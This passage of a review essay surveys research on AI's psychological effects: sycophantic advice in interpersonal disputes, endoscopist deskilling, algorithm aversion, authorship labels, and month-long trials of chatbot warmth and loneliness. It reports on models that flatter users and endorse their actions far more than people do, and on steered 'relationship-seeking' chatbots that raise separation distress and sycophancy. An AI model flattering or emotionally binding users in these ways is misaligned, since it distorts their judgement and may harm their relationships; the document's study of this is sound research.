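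Across their tests, Cheng and colleagues found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. For ordinary advice questions, this figure excludes replies that took no explicit side, which made up more than two-thirds of a typical model's replies to those questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, fixing their analyses in advance. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two chatbots for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), they instructed one copy of GPT-4o to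 treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and another to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. People who had discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot were about 10 per cent less willing to take these steps than those who had talked to the critical one, a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right. In the imagined disputes, willingness to take these steps was 21 to 28 per cent lower. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

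These experiments compared flattering replies with critical ones, and had no control group that received neutral replies or had no conversation at all. The gap between the groups could therefore mean that criticism made people more contrite, that flattery made them less so, or both. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval.

Another limitation is that nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, whereas in the imagined ones a crowd had at least judged the poster to be in the wrong. The critical chatbot followed the same instructions with everyone, including people with little to apologise for. The experiments give strong evidence that an AI system's stance can change how people see their own conduct after one conversation, but weaker evidence that people's judgement became worse. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions,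 so their results don't show whether any friendship suffered.

Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering AI. They rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent better and were 13 per cent more willing to use it for similar questions. They also trusted its competence and morals 6 to 9 per cent more. The scale for moral trust included trust in the AI's goodwill, which is the kind of trust the grieving man has in his chatbot.

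Several things may explain this preference. People enjoy hearing that they behaved well, and earlier research found that they judge an algorithm to be fairer when its decision favours them. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and readers can easily overlook it if nobody raises it. Participants frequently called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in one of the experiments, flattery had a larger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. Participants also gave their ratings straight after the conversation, before an unresolved quarrel could harm them, much as raters do when they judge replies for training.

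Distrusting AI gave people little protection against its flattery. In one experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that AI had. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but flattery had about the same effect on their judgement under either label, making them more certain that they were right.

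"Dependence" in the paper's title refers to participants' stated willingness to use the model again. That is much weaker than emotional dependence, which means needing an AI system to regulate one's feelings.

### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

Researchers can use medicine to test whether AI weakens skills that people already have. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

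Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether AI was used. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

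Every endoscopist in the study had used AI, so there was no comparison group to show what else changed that winter. The detection rate with AI suggests that something did. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives it as 25.3 per cent, lower than the rate without AI before AI was introduced. Yet a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 points. Either the endoscopists had become so much worse that AI could not make up the difference, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If the patients differed, the true loss of skill was smaller than 6 points.

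Skills built over decades would also be unlikely to decay within three months. A change in attention seems more likely, since endoscopists who get used to markers on the screen may search less carefully on days without them. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

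Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards, so AI made no clear difference at any stage. Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. But the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the later examinations, which raised the last figure. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between endoscopists, that figure was about the same as the rate before AI.

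This is reassuring about skills that endoscopists already had, but less so about skills they were still learning. For the less experienced group, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and one might expect their unaided detection to improve with that much practice. We can't tell whether AI held them back, because the trial had no similar group who trained without it.

The two studies reached different conclusions, but their results are compatible. Both report odds ratios, where 1 means no change and values below 1 mean less detection. Budzyń and colleagues estimated 0.69, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. For experienced endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues estimated 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A true value between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both, and would lower a detection rate of 28 per cent to between 23 and 26 per cent, which would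 matter to patients.

The studies also measured different things. The Polish endoscopists might have missed more small adenomas, which the Norwegian measure would not have counted. They also had AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues' trial is therefore the better guide to whether people keep a skill after they stop using AI. The Polish result is a reason to study how having AI only on some days affects attention.

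A third study, from Japan, followed endoscopists for three years. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it a reassuring signal. According to a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), detection without AI kept improving throughout the study, but examinations without AI also found more large adenomas than those with AI, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. If so, the harm would come from using AI rather than from losing access to it. The study was observational, however, so more patients with cancer may have been examined without AI.

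### Performance and distress

Liu and colleagues counted solved and skipped problems, and the colonoscopy researchers counted examinations that found adenomas. Neither group reports asking participants how they felt. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma may never find out, in which case the patient is harmed but the endoscopist feels no distress.

Skipping problems comes closest to psychological harm, because it could reflect a loss of motivation. But that loss would have to last to count as harm, and skipping problems within minutes of losing the assistant doesn't show that it did. The participants also had no money at stake, so some may have seen no reason to make the effort.

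Cheng and colleagues found that a form of confidence was higher after flattery. Someone who is surer that she was right may damage a friendship while feeling fine, so a questionnaire about mood would not detect the problem.

Favero and colleagues describe a cycle in which students who doubt their ability use AI to compensate, avoid challenges, and so come to doubt themselves more. They also cite research on students who feel shame or anxiety when using AI conflicts with their values about effort and honesty, and on students who understand AI's limits and report more belief in their own ability. Their review contains no new measurements, and such associations do not show whether the low confidence or the heavy use came first.

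A small addition to the fractions experiment would help answer that question. Just before the last three problems, researchers could ask everyone how anxious they felt and how many they expected to solve, then repeat the whole test a week later. If, both times, people who had lost the assistant expected to do worse than they actually did, the assistant would have damaged their confidence as well as reducing their practice. If they expected to do better than they did, they would be overconfident, and encouragement would make that worse.

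## Experiments on avoiding algorithms

Most participants in the experiments on over-reliance accepted the AI's help, but in other experiments people have turned down an algorithm that would have earned them more money. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five such experiments with a total of 2,367 people.

### Betting against the better forecaster

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They read details of real MBA students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each had been, as a percentile of the class. The researchers had built a statistical model that made predictions from the same details.

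The experiment randomly split participants into four equal groups. The first group made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off each one was. The second saw the model's predictions and errors, the third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten predictions in the next round. They made their own ten predictions either way, and each prediction that counted earned them a dollar if it fell within five percentiles of the truth.

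Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, this was true even of people who had seen the model outperform them. In the fourth, the difference could have been due to chance.

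People who saw their own errors were not significantly less likely to bet on themselves, so errors reduced support for the algorithm more than for a person. Confidence ratings showed a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's predictions. People's confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own predictions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

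People had some reason to be unimpressed by the MBA model, which was off by about 22 percentiles on average, compared with about 25 for someone who answered "50" every time. But the effect also appeared when people predicted how US states rank by number of departing airline passengers, a task where the model made about half as much error as they did.

Disappointment explains part of the result. In the larger airline experiment, with 1,036 people, the control group expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed 6. People who had seen only the model's predictions expected it to get 15 right, still more than the 9 they expected to get right themselves. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55 per cent bet on it if they had seen it perform, compared with 63 per cent if they had not.

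Pride can't be the whole explanation either, because the effect remained when 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. Participants believed that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That would be a good reason to prefer a person who will make predictions for years, but nobody in the MBA experiments received feedback during the paid predictions, so they had no chance to improve.

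### A little control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could adjust it. They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' results on a maths test, and told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent used them. In the group that could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent used the model, and the group's predictions were more accurate.

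The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a later experiment with 816 people, 71 per cent used the model when they could move its forecasts by 10 percentiles and 68 per cent when they could move them by only 2, compared with 47 per cent when they couldn't adjust them at all. Two percentiles is small compared with a typical error of 17.5, so people probably valued having a say more than the accuracy it could add. In another experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model kept more confidence in it after seeing its errors.

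Using the model more did not always improve predictions. When people could overrule 10 of the model's 20 airline forecasts by any amount, 77 per cent used the model, but they did no better than people who could not change its forecasts. Some made large changes that spoiled good forecasts. People might also accept a bad algorithm if they have a token power to adjust it, since most of these participants committed to using the model before seeing any results.

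### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency, in which people give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The weight on advice is the distance they moved divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

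Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 50 per cent.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice of 163 pounds. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 45 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for those who thought it came from other people. People also gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm when they predicted the chart positions of songs (37 per cent compared with 21) and how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another (38 compared with 26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict this last result, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to the advice labelled as human.

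Both teams used the airline task, which makes some of their results easier to compare.

| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | What people knew about its errors | Power to adjust it | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | Another participant | Nothing | None | 88% |
| Logg and colleagues | Themselves | Nothing | None | 66% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018 | Themselves | Its average error | None | 47% |
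| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018 | Themselves | Its average error | Up to 5 ranks | 75% |

The experiments differed in pay and in the number of forecasts at stake, so the comparison between the two teams' results is only suggestive. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, the share of participants choosing the algorithm fell by 22 percentage points when the alternative was their own judgement, so some apparent distrust of machines is confidence in oneself. *Knowing About Knowing* supports this with a study of 249 people solving logic problems, in which those who overestimated their own performance relied too little on AI.

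People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whether they have seen it make mistakes. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants never did. As Logg and colleagues point out, the control groups in the 2015 experiments had not seen the model make mistakes either, and those groups chose it at least as often as the human. The two papers' findings therefore conflict much less than their titles suggest.

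Expertise lowered the use of advice, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions on business and world politics to 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals. The professionals largely ignored the advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than those the public made with advice from an algorithm.

Even people who favour algorithms may use them too little. Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's guesses. Participants moved only about a third of the way towards the advice, although adopting it outright would have been best. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not predict how they used the advice.

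### A rule for aversion and appreciation

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* by Xin Qin and colleagues, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to them as individuals. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and humans by 0.50 otherwise.

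MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI system because they feel that medical decisions depend on their own circumstances. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* also reports a strong preference for human experts, apparently more so in health care than in finance. Health decisions are both more serious and more personal than most financial ones, so this comparison can't show whether seriousness or personal circumstances matter more.

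The rule describes averages. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, 80 per cent of new studies that meet both conditions should show effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still show aversion. The rule also depends on the judgement of coders. MIT Sloan explains that they rated AI's perceived capability and the need for personalisation in each context. They did not measure whether the AI was actually better. The meta-analysis counts a preference for a human as aversion even when the AI is less capable and the preference is sensible.

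### The same words under a human or an AI label

Language models let researchers keep the wording the same and change only the name attached to it. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) showed 556 people pairs of passages that told the same story in a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. The French writer Raymond Queneau wrote one passage, which participants read in translation, and GPT-4 wrote the other. Participants chose which passage matched the style better.

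Participants chose GPT-4's passage 55 per cent of the time without labels, 48 per cent with correct labels and 62 per cent when the labels were swapped. The labels shifted choices by about 14 percentage points, a small effect by the usual convention (Cohen's h = 0.28). Part of this effect may be respect for a famous author, since the human label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin found the same bias when they repeated the test with plainer labels, but they used only language models as judges in that test.

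*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot sold as effectively as professional salespeople, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine. Cheng and colleagues found that people also trusted advice about quarrels more when it was labeled as coming from a human.

The effect sizes for style and sales do not apply to messages of sympathy. A forecast is equally useful whoever makes it, but part of the comfort in a kind message comes from knowing that somebody cared enough to write it. A reader who finds the same message less comforting when it is labelled as AI-written may have judged its wording correctly but miss knowing that a person cared.

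### Whether aversion is fading

If the meta-analysis is right, better AI should reduce aversion on impersonal tasks, because more people will think AI is more capable than a human adviser. It should do less for personal decisions. Better quality may also not be enough. Readers in the Queneau experiment slightly preferred the AI's passages when they didn't know who had written them, but labelling those passages as AI-written still reduced support for them.

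The large reviews provide little evidence about the trend in aversion. The latest articles in the *Psychological Bulletin* analysis date from 2022, so it mostly describes attitudes to older systems. It found stronger aversion in countries with more internet use, which suggests that familiarity with technology is not enough to remove it. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) set out to track resistance over time in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*. They found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people, and they describe resistance as rapidly evolving and often an artefact of how researchers study it.

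*People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people still found health advice more credible from nurses than from AI, although the advice itself often mattered more than its source. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) mentions a shift in public trust as AI has become more capable, but its experiments tested language models rather than people. To measure a trend, researchers would need to repeat one experiment with the same wording every year or two, because comparing different studies from different years confuses changes in people with changes in the questions.

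### Help that people turn down

Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments lost about 40 cents by betting on themselves. Nobody measured whether they felt worse, and the label experiments were about judgements and purchases. The claim that aversion causes psychological harm therefore needs different evidence. Aversion could cause such harm in at least three ways.

Algorithm aversion can cause harm when people in distress refuse a tool that would have helped them. Suppose a chatbot programme would relieve 20 of every 100 people who would otherwise get no help, but 30 of the 100 refuse it because it is AI. If those 30 would have benefited as much as the rest, 6 people remain distressed whom the programme would have relieved. If half of those who refuse find a therapist who helps them at least as much, the number falls to 3.

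Each step of that calculation needs its own evidence, and so far the evidence is indirect. People's preference for humans in personal and medical decisions makes it plausible that some would refuse a chatbot. The experiments De Freitas cites, in which companion chatbots temporarily relieved loneliness, suggest that some of them would miss a benefit, though perhaps only a brief one. Evidence is missing on what happens to those who refuse. Chatbot trials enrol people who are willing to use one, so the results may overstate what reluctant people would gain. Researchers could offer the same programme to two groups under different descriptions, measure the difference in acceptance, and compare the mood of everyone in both groups months later, including those who refused.

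### Working under a system one distrusts

People in a betting experiment can refuse to use the algorithm, but a warehouse worker usually can't refuse one that sets their shifts. Having to obey a system that seems unfair or unreliable could be a lasting source of stress. Parasuraman and Riley would have called some of these cases abuse of automation.

The follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues contains a mild version of this situation. In their last experiment, with 818 people, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process. But dissatisfaction with ten forecasts in an online study is very different from stress at work.

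The *Psychological Bulletin* analysis includes experiments on how fair people find algorithmic hiring and management, and one on social stress from negative feedback by computers. It combines their results into a single measure of preference for AI or humans, so it doesn't estimate stress. Surveys of workers would also make it hard to isolate the effect of distrust, because a system that people distrust may also monitor them closely or cut their hours, which could make them just as unhappy if a human manager did it. Giving two groups identical schedules, but telling only one that software made them, would show how much distress comes from the algorithm itself.

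### Shame and social penalty

People may also suffer because others disapprove of their using AI. Dietvorst and colleagues cite experimental work by Shaffer and colleagues (2013) showing that people judge professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. The label experiments suggest that writers may be judged similarly, with readers thinking less of the same text once they learn that AI produced it. People who expect this reaction have a reason to hide their use of AI, and hiding it could make them anxious.

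Evidence about the person being judged is weaker. Some of the students in Favero and colleagues' review who felt ashamed of using AI may have been ashamed of copying. Shame can also drive people towards AI, as it did for the students in Pal and colleagues' interviews who avoided teaching assistants. The experiments on judgement did not follow anyone long enough to show whether a colleague's harsh judgement does lasting harm.

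### Justified caution

Much avoidance of AI may be reasonable. In the betting experiments, the researchers had checked that the model was better, but someone choosing a health app often has only the company's claim that it works. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing facts has good reason to be wary of its next answer. People can also be right that their case is unusual, since a model can't account for details it wasn't given. Logg and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to trust close friends over an algorithm whose workings are hidden on matters of personal taste. Others may avoid a chatbot, however accurate, because they don't want a company to hold their secrets.

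This defence doesn't cover the participants who watched the model beat them and then bet against it. They had evidence from the task itself, and neither privacy nor taste was at stake. Most refusals in daily life fall in between, and one way to classify them is by what would change the person's mind. A cautious patient would take the program's advice once good trials in patients like her showed that it did better than her doctor, but an averse patient would still refuse.

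## Month-long randomised trials of emotional attachment

No single laboratory session could reproduce the year of evenings the grieving man spent with his chatbot. Betting for or against a forecasting model, for example, takes a few minutes. Several teams have come closer to his experience by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot every day for weeks, or to stop using one.

The most detailed of these studies is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They studied how an AI's relationship-seeking behaviour affects people over a month. This means behaviour such as simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user.

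### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers while it runs. It works as a direction. If it points from formal replies towards friendly ones, adding it makes the model friendlier and subtracting it makes the model more formal. Multiplying the vector by a number, written λ, sets the dose:

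new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply encouraged a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They applied it to one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta that is much smaller than leading systems. The trial used five doses from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), where 0 left the model's behaviour unchanged. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at a dose of 0.28.

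The researchers steered the model instead of writing "be friendly" in its instructions because a participant can undo an instruction by asking for a different style. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" moved models with written personas by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The same kind of request moved the steered model by less than a quarter of a point, though the steering was slightly stronger than in the trial.

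The vector increased sycophancy as well as friendliness. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5. People who talked to the warmer versions so probably got both more affection and more agreement, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

### The two groups of participants

In the main study, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose and a topic. Half the participants discussed their feelings and personal lives, while the other half debated UK policy with an AI that argued in favour of each proposal. The researchers also randomly gave half the participants a model with summaries of its earlier conversations with them. For the rest, the model started afresh each day. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation,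 91 per cent reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the arms.

A separate study gave 1,506 other people a single session, with dose, topic and memory randomly assigned in the same way, and questioned them again about a month later. These participants came from the same recruitment pool, but people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. The comparison between a month of conversations and a single session is therefore not randomised, unlike comparisons of dose, topic or memory within each study.

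Kirk and colleagues can show how the effects of a warm chatbot differ from those of a cold one. But because neither study had a group that never talked to the AI, they have much weaker evidence about the effects of using a chatbot at all.

### Liking it less and missing it more

Participants rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions (positive doses) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (negative doses). By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so the rise contributed slightly more to narrowing the gap. Participants found the two about equally helpful throughout. Developers who collect ratings after only one conversation are therefore measuring the advantage of warmth when it is largest.

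To measure separation distress, Kirk and colleagues asked people every week how much they agreed with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Over the month, distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1, perhaps because very emotional displays from a machine put people off. The median 2025 model, at 0.28, is a little over halfway from neutral to that peak.

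The average distress score was above 40 across all the versions, so people reported some sadness even when their chatbot was formal and distant. Some of this sadness may have been regret at losing an enjoyable, paid routine, since 93 per cent of participants said they enjoyed the study. That regret can't easily explain the 6-point difference, because the routine and the pay were the same for everyone.

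Distress rose by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm versions, even as people found those versions less engaging. The theory of wanting and liking predicts this pattern. But the rise came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect sadness about the ending rather than a growing craving for the conversations. Kirk and colleagues also did not test whether cues such as notifications triggered an urge to talk.

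They also calculated a trend for each person, using separation distress as the measure of wanting, and sorted people into four groups.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23 per cent of people who came to want the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. That figure means little without a comparison. Wanting rose in 68 per cent of people and liking fell in 41 per cent, so about 28 per cent would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The observed share was lower because wanting and liking tended to move together.

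The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern, which implies rates of roughly 25 per cent with the warm versions and 21 per cent with the cold. This evidence is borderline because Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test (p = 0.025), and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. The evidence is stronger for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, the combination closest to how people use companion chatbots. This group had one extra case for every 11 people, compared with people who debated policy with a cold version (p = 0.002).

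Epidemiologists call such figures the "number needed to harm", but the event counted here is a combination of two trends in questionnaire answers, which isn't in itself psychological harm. Someone could fit the pattern because their liking slipped by a point or two and they felt a little sad on the last day.

### Saying goodbye

Questionnaires about attachment tend to elicit polite answers, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Even so, 44 per cent said goodbye, and their average separation distress was 66, compared with 36 among those who finished immediately.

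Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm versions, but they were also more common than expected with the coldest version, and the warm and cold versions did not differ overall. About 16 per cent of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single session. This suggests more than politeness, although it is one of the comparisons that Kirk and colleagues did not randomise.

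Warm versions also moved people's view of their chatbot 14 points from "tool" towards "friend", although most still placed it nearer to a tool. They raised interest in seeking AI companionship in future by 6 points, and emotional topics raised it by 7.5 points. Memory, which companion apps advertise heavily, made little difference to most outcomes, even though people clearly noticed it. One reason may be that the warm versions seemed to remember people even when they had no memory.

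These results are relevant to the dispute over whether such bonds are true attachment. They show that a company can increase separation distress by changing a model's manner, which earlier surveys of devoted users could not establish. But the trials did not offer participants another friendly chatbot, so it is unclear whether those who missed the conversations would have been just as happy with one.

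### Mood and mental health after a month

Kirk and colleagues gave people standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Average emotional health was the same with warm and cold chatbots (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), and social health did not differ clearly (0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10). The warm versions left people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month.

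People randomly assigned to talk about their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people assigned to debate policy. This effect is tiny. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had discussed emotions would have the better score about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the topic had made no difference.

It's also unclear whether emotional talk did any harm. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotions for a month were no worse off, while those who debated policy issues such as housing or taxes were about 0.09 standard deviations better off. This suggests that people who confided in the AI missed a small benefit rather than being harmed. But this comparison was not randomised, and people who signed up for a month of daily conversations may have differed from those who signed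 up for a single session.

### Heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a second four-week trial, which is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. In the trial, 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers work at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, and OpenAI also analysed records of real ChatGPT conversations.

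Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to an AI that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. They detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes.

Fang and colleagues found that participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier. Participants could talk to it for as long as they liked. Because usage time was not randomly assigned, this link is a correlation, and the trial's randomisation does not strengthen it.

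A participant whose relationship ends in the second week might be lonelier by the fourth, and talk to the chatbot for an hour a night because she has nobody else to talk to. She would appear in the data as a heavy user whose loneliness rose, even if the chatbot was the only thing that helped. Adjusting for initial loneliness would not remove the problem, because she wasn't lonely at the start. Heavy use may still be a useful warning sign that someone is struggling, but researchers can't infer from it what would happen if that person used the chatbot less.

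### Assigning more AI, or less

Researchers have to assign the amount of use to find out whether it matters. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their participants in France to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants.

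The people asked to talk to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, reported more depressive feelings, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov adds that they saw friends and family less, although they rated the conversations as pleasant. This comparison supports the theory of social displacement and counts against the hope that an ordinary chatbot will act as a secure base.

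Fréget and colleagues set out their hypotheses beforehand in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). They thought the conversations might help people reflect and cope or make them dwell on their problems, and that AI might strengthen people's relationships or replace them. Because they had committed to the same outcome measures whichever way the results went, they are unlikely to have selected the negative results afterwards.

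The result has three weaknesses. First, participants reported their own loneliness and knew which group they were in, and being told to discuss their feelings every day may have drawn their attention to feelings they would otherwise not have noticed. A count of dinners eaten alone is less open to this problem. Second, the trial had no group that discussed the same concerns every day with a friend or wrote about them in a diary, so the harm may have come from dwelling on problems and have little to do with AI. Kirk and colleagues' finding on emotional topics fits that explanation, as does Louis Fréget's suggestion to Osmonbekov that AI may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, much as sycophantic advice did in the experiments on quarrels. Third, participants were following an instruction, and someone who opens a chatbot only on bad evenings might get more from it than someone who has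 to find something personal to say every day.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and those who took it met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after they resumed using AI, they were still less lonely than the one-day control group (−0.16, p = 0.02).

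Productivity, rather than companionship, was the most frequent use of AI for 84 per cent of participants. During the break, some came into contact with other people by asking them for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. Conversely, the students who used AI at two in the morning to avoid asking a teaching assistant gave up that kind of contact. If Zhao and colleagues are right, an AI system can displace human company without any emotional bond, by answering questions that people used to ask each other.

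The evidence for the loneliness effect is moderate, and people who agree to give up ChatGPT for a fortnight may already suspect that they'd be better off without it. But the French and American trials changed AI use in opposite directions and their results agree, which makes each more believable.

### Relief that doesn't last

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict all this. In its experiments, an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, and more than watching YouTube videos, journaling or doing nothing. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard, which mattered more than how well the chatbot conversed.

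In a further study, people who used a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, but De Freitas notes that the benefit did not build up from one session to the next. His team's results and the French trial's can both be right. If a conversation lowers someone's loneliness by 5 points and the effect is gone by morning, a rating taken straight afterwards will show relief every day, while a rating taken at the end of the month will show none. The same person could even be getting slowly lonelier, if the evening's relief kept him from phoning a friend.

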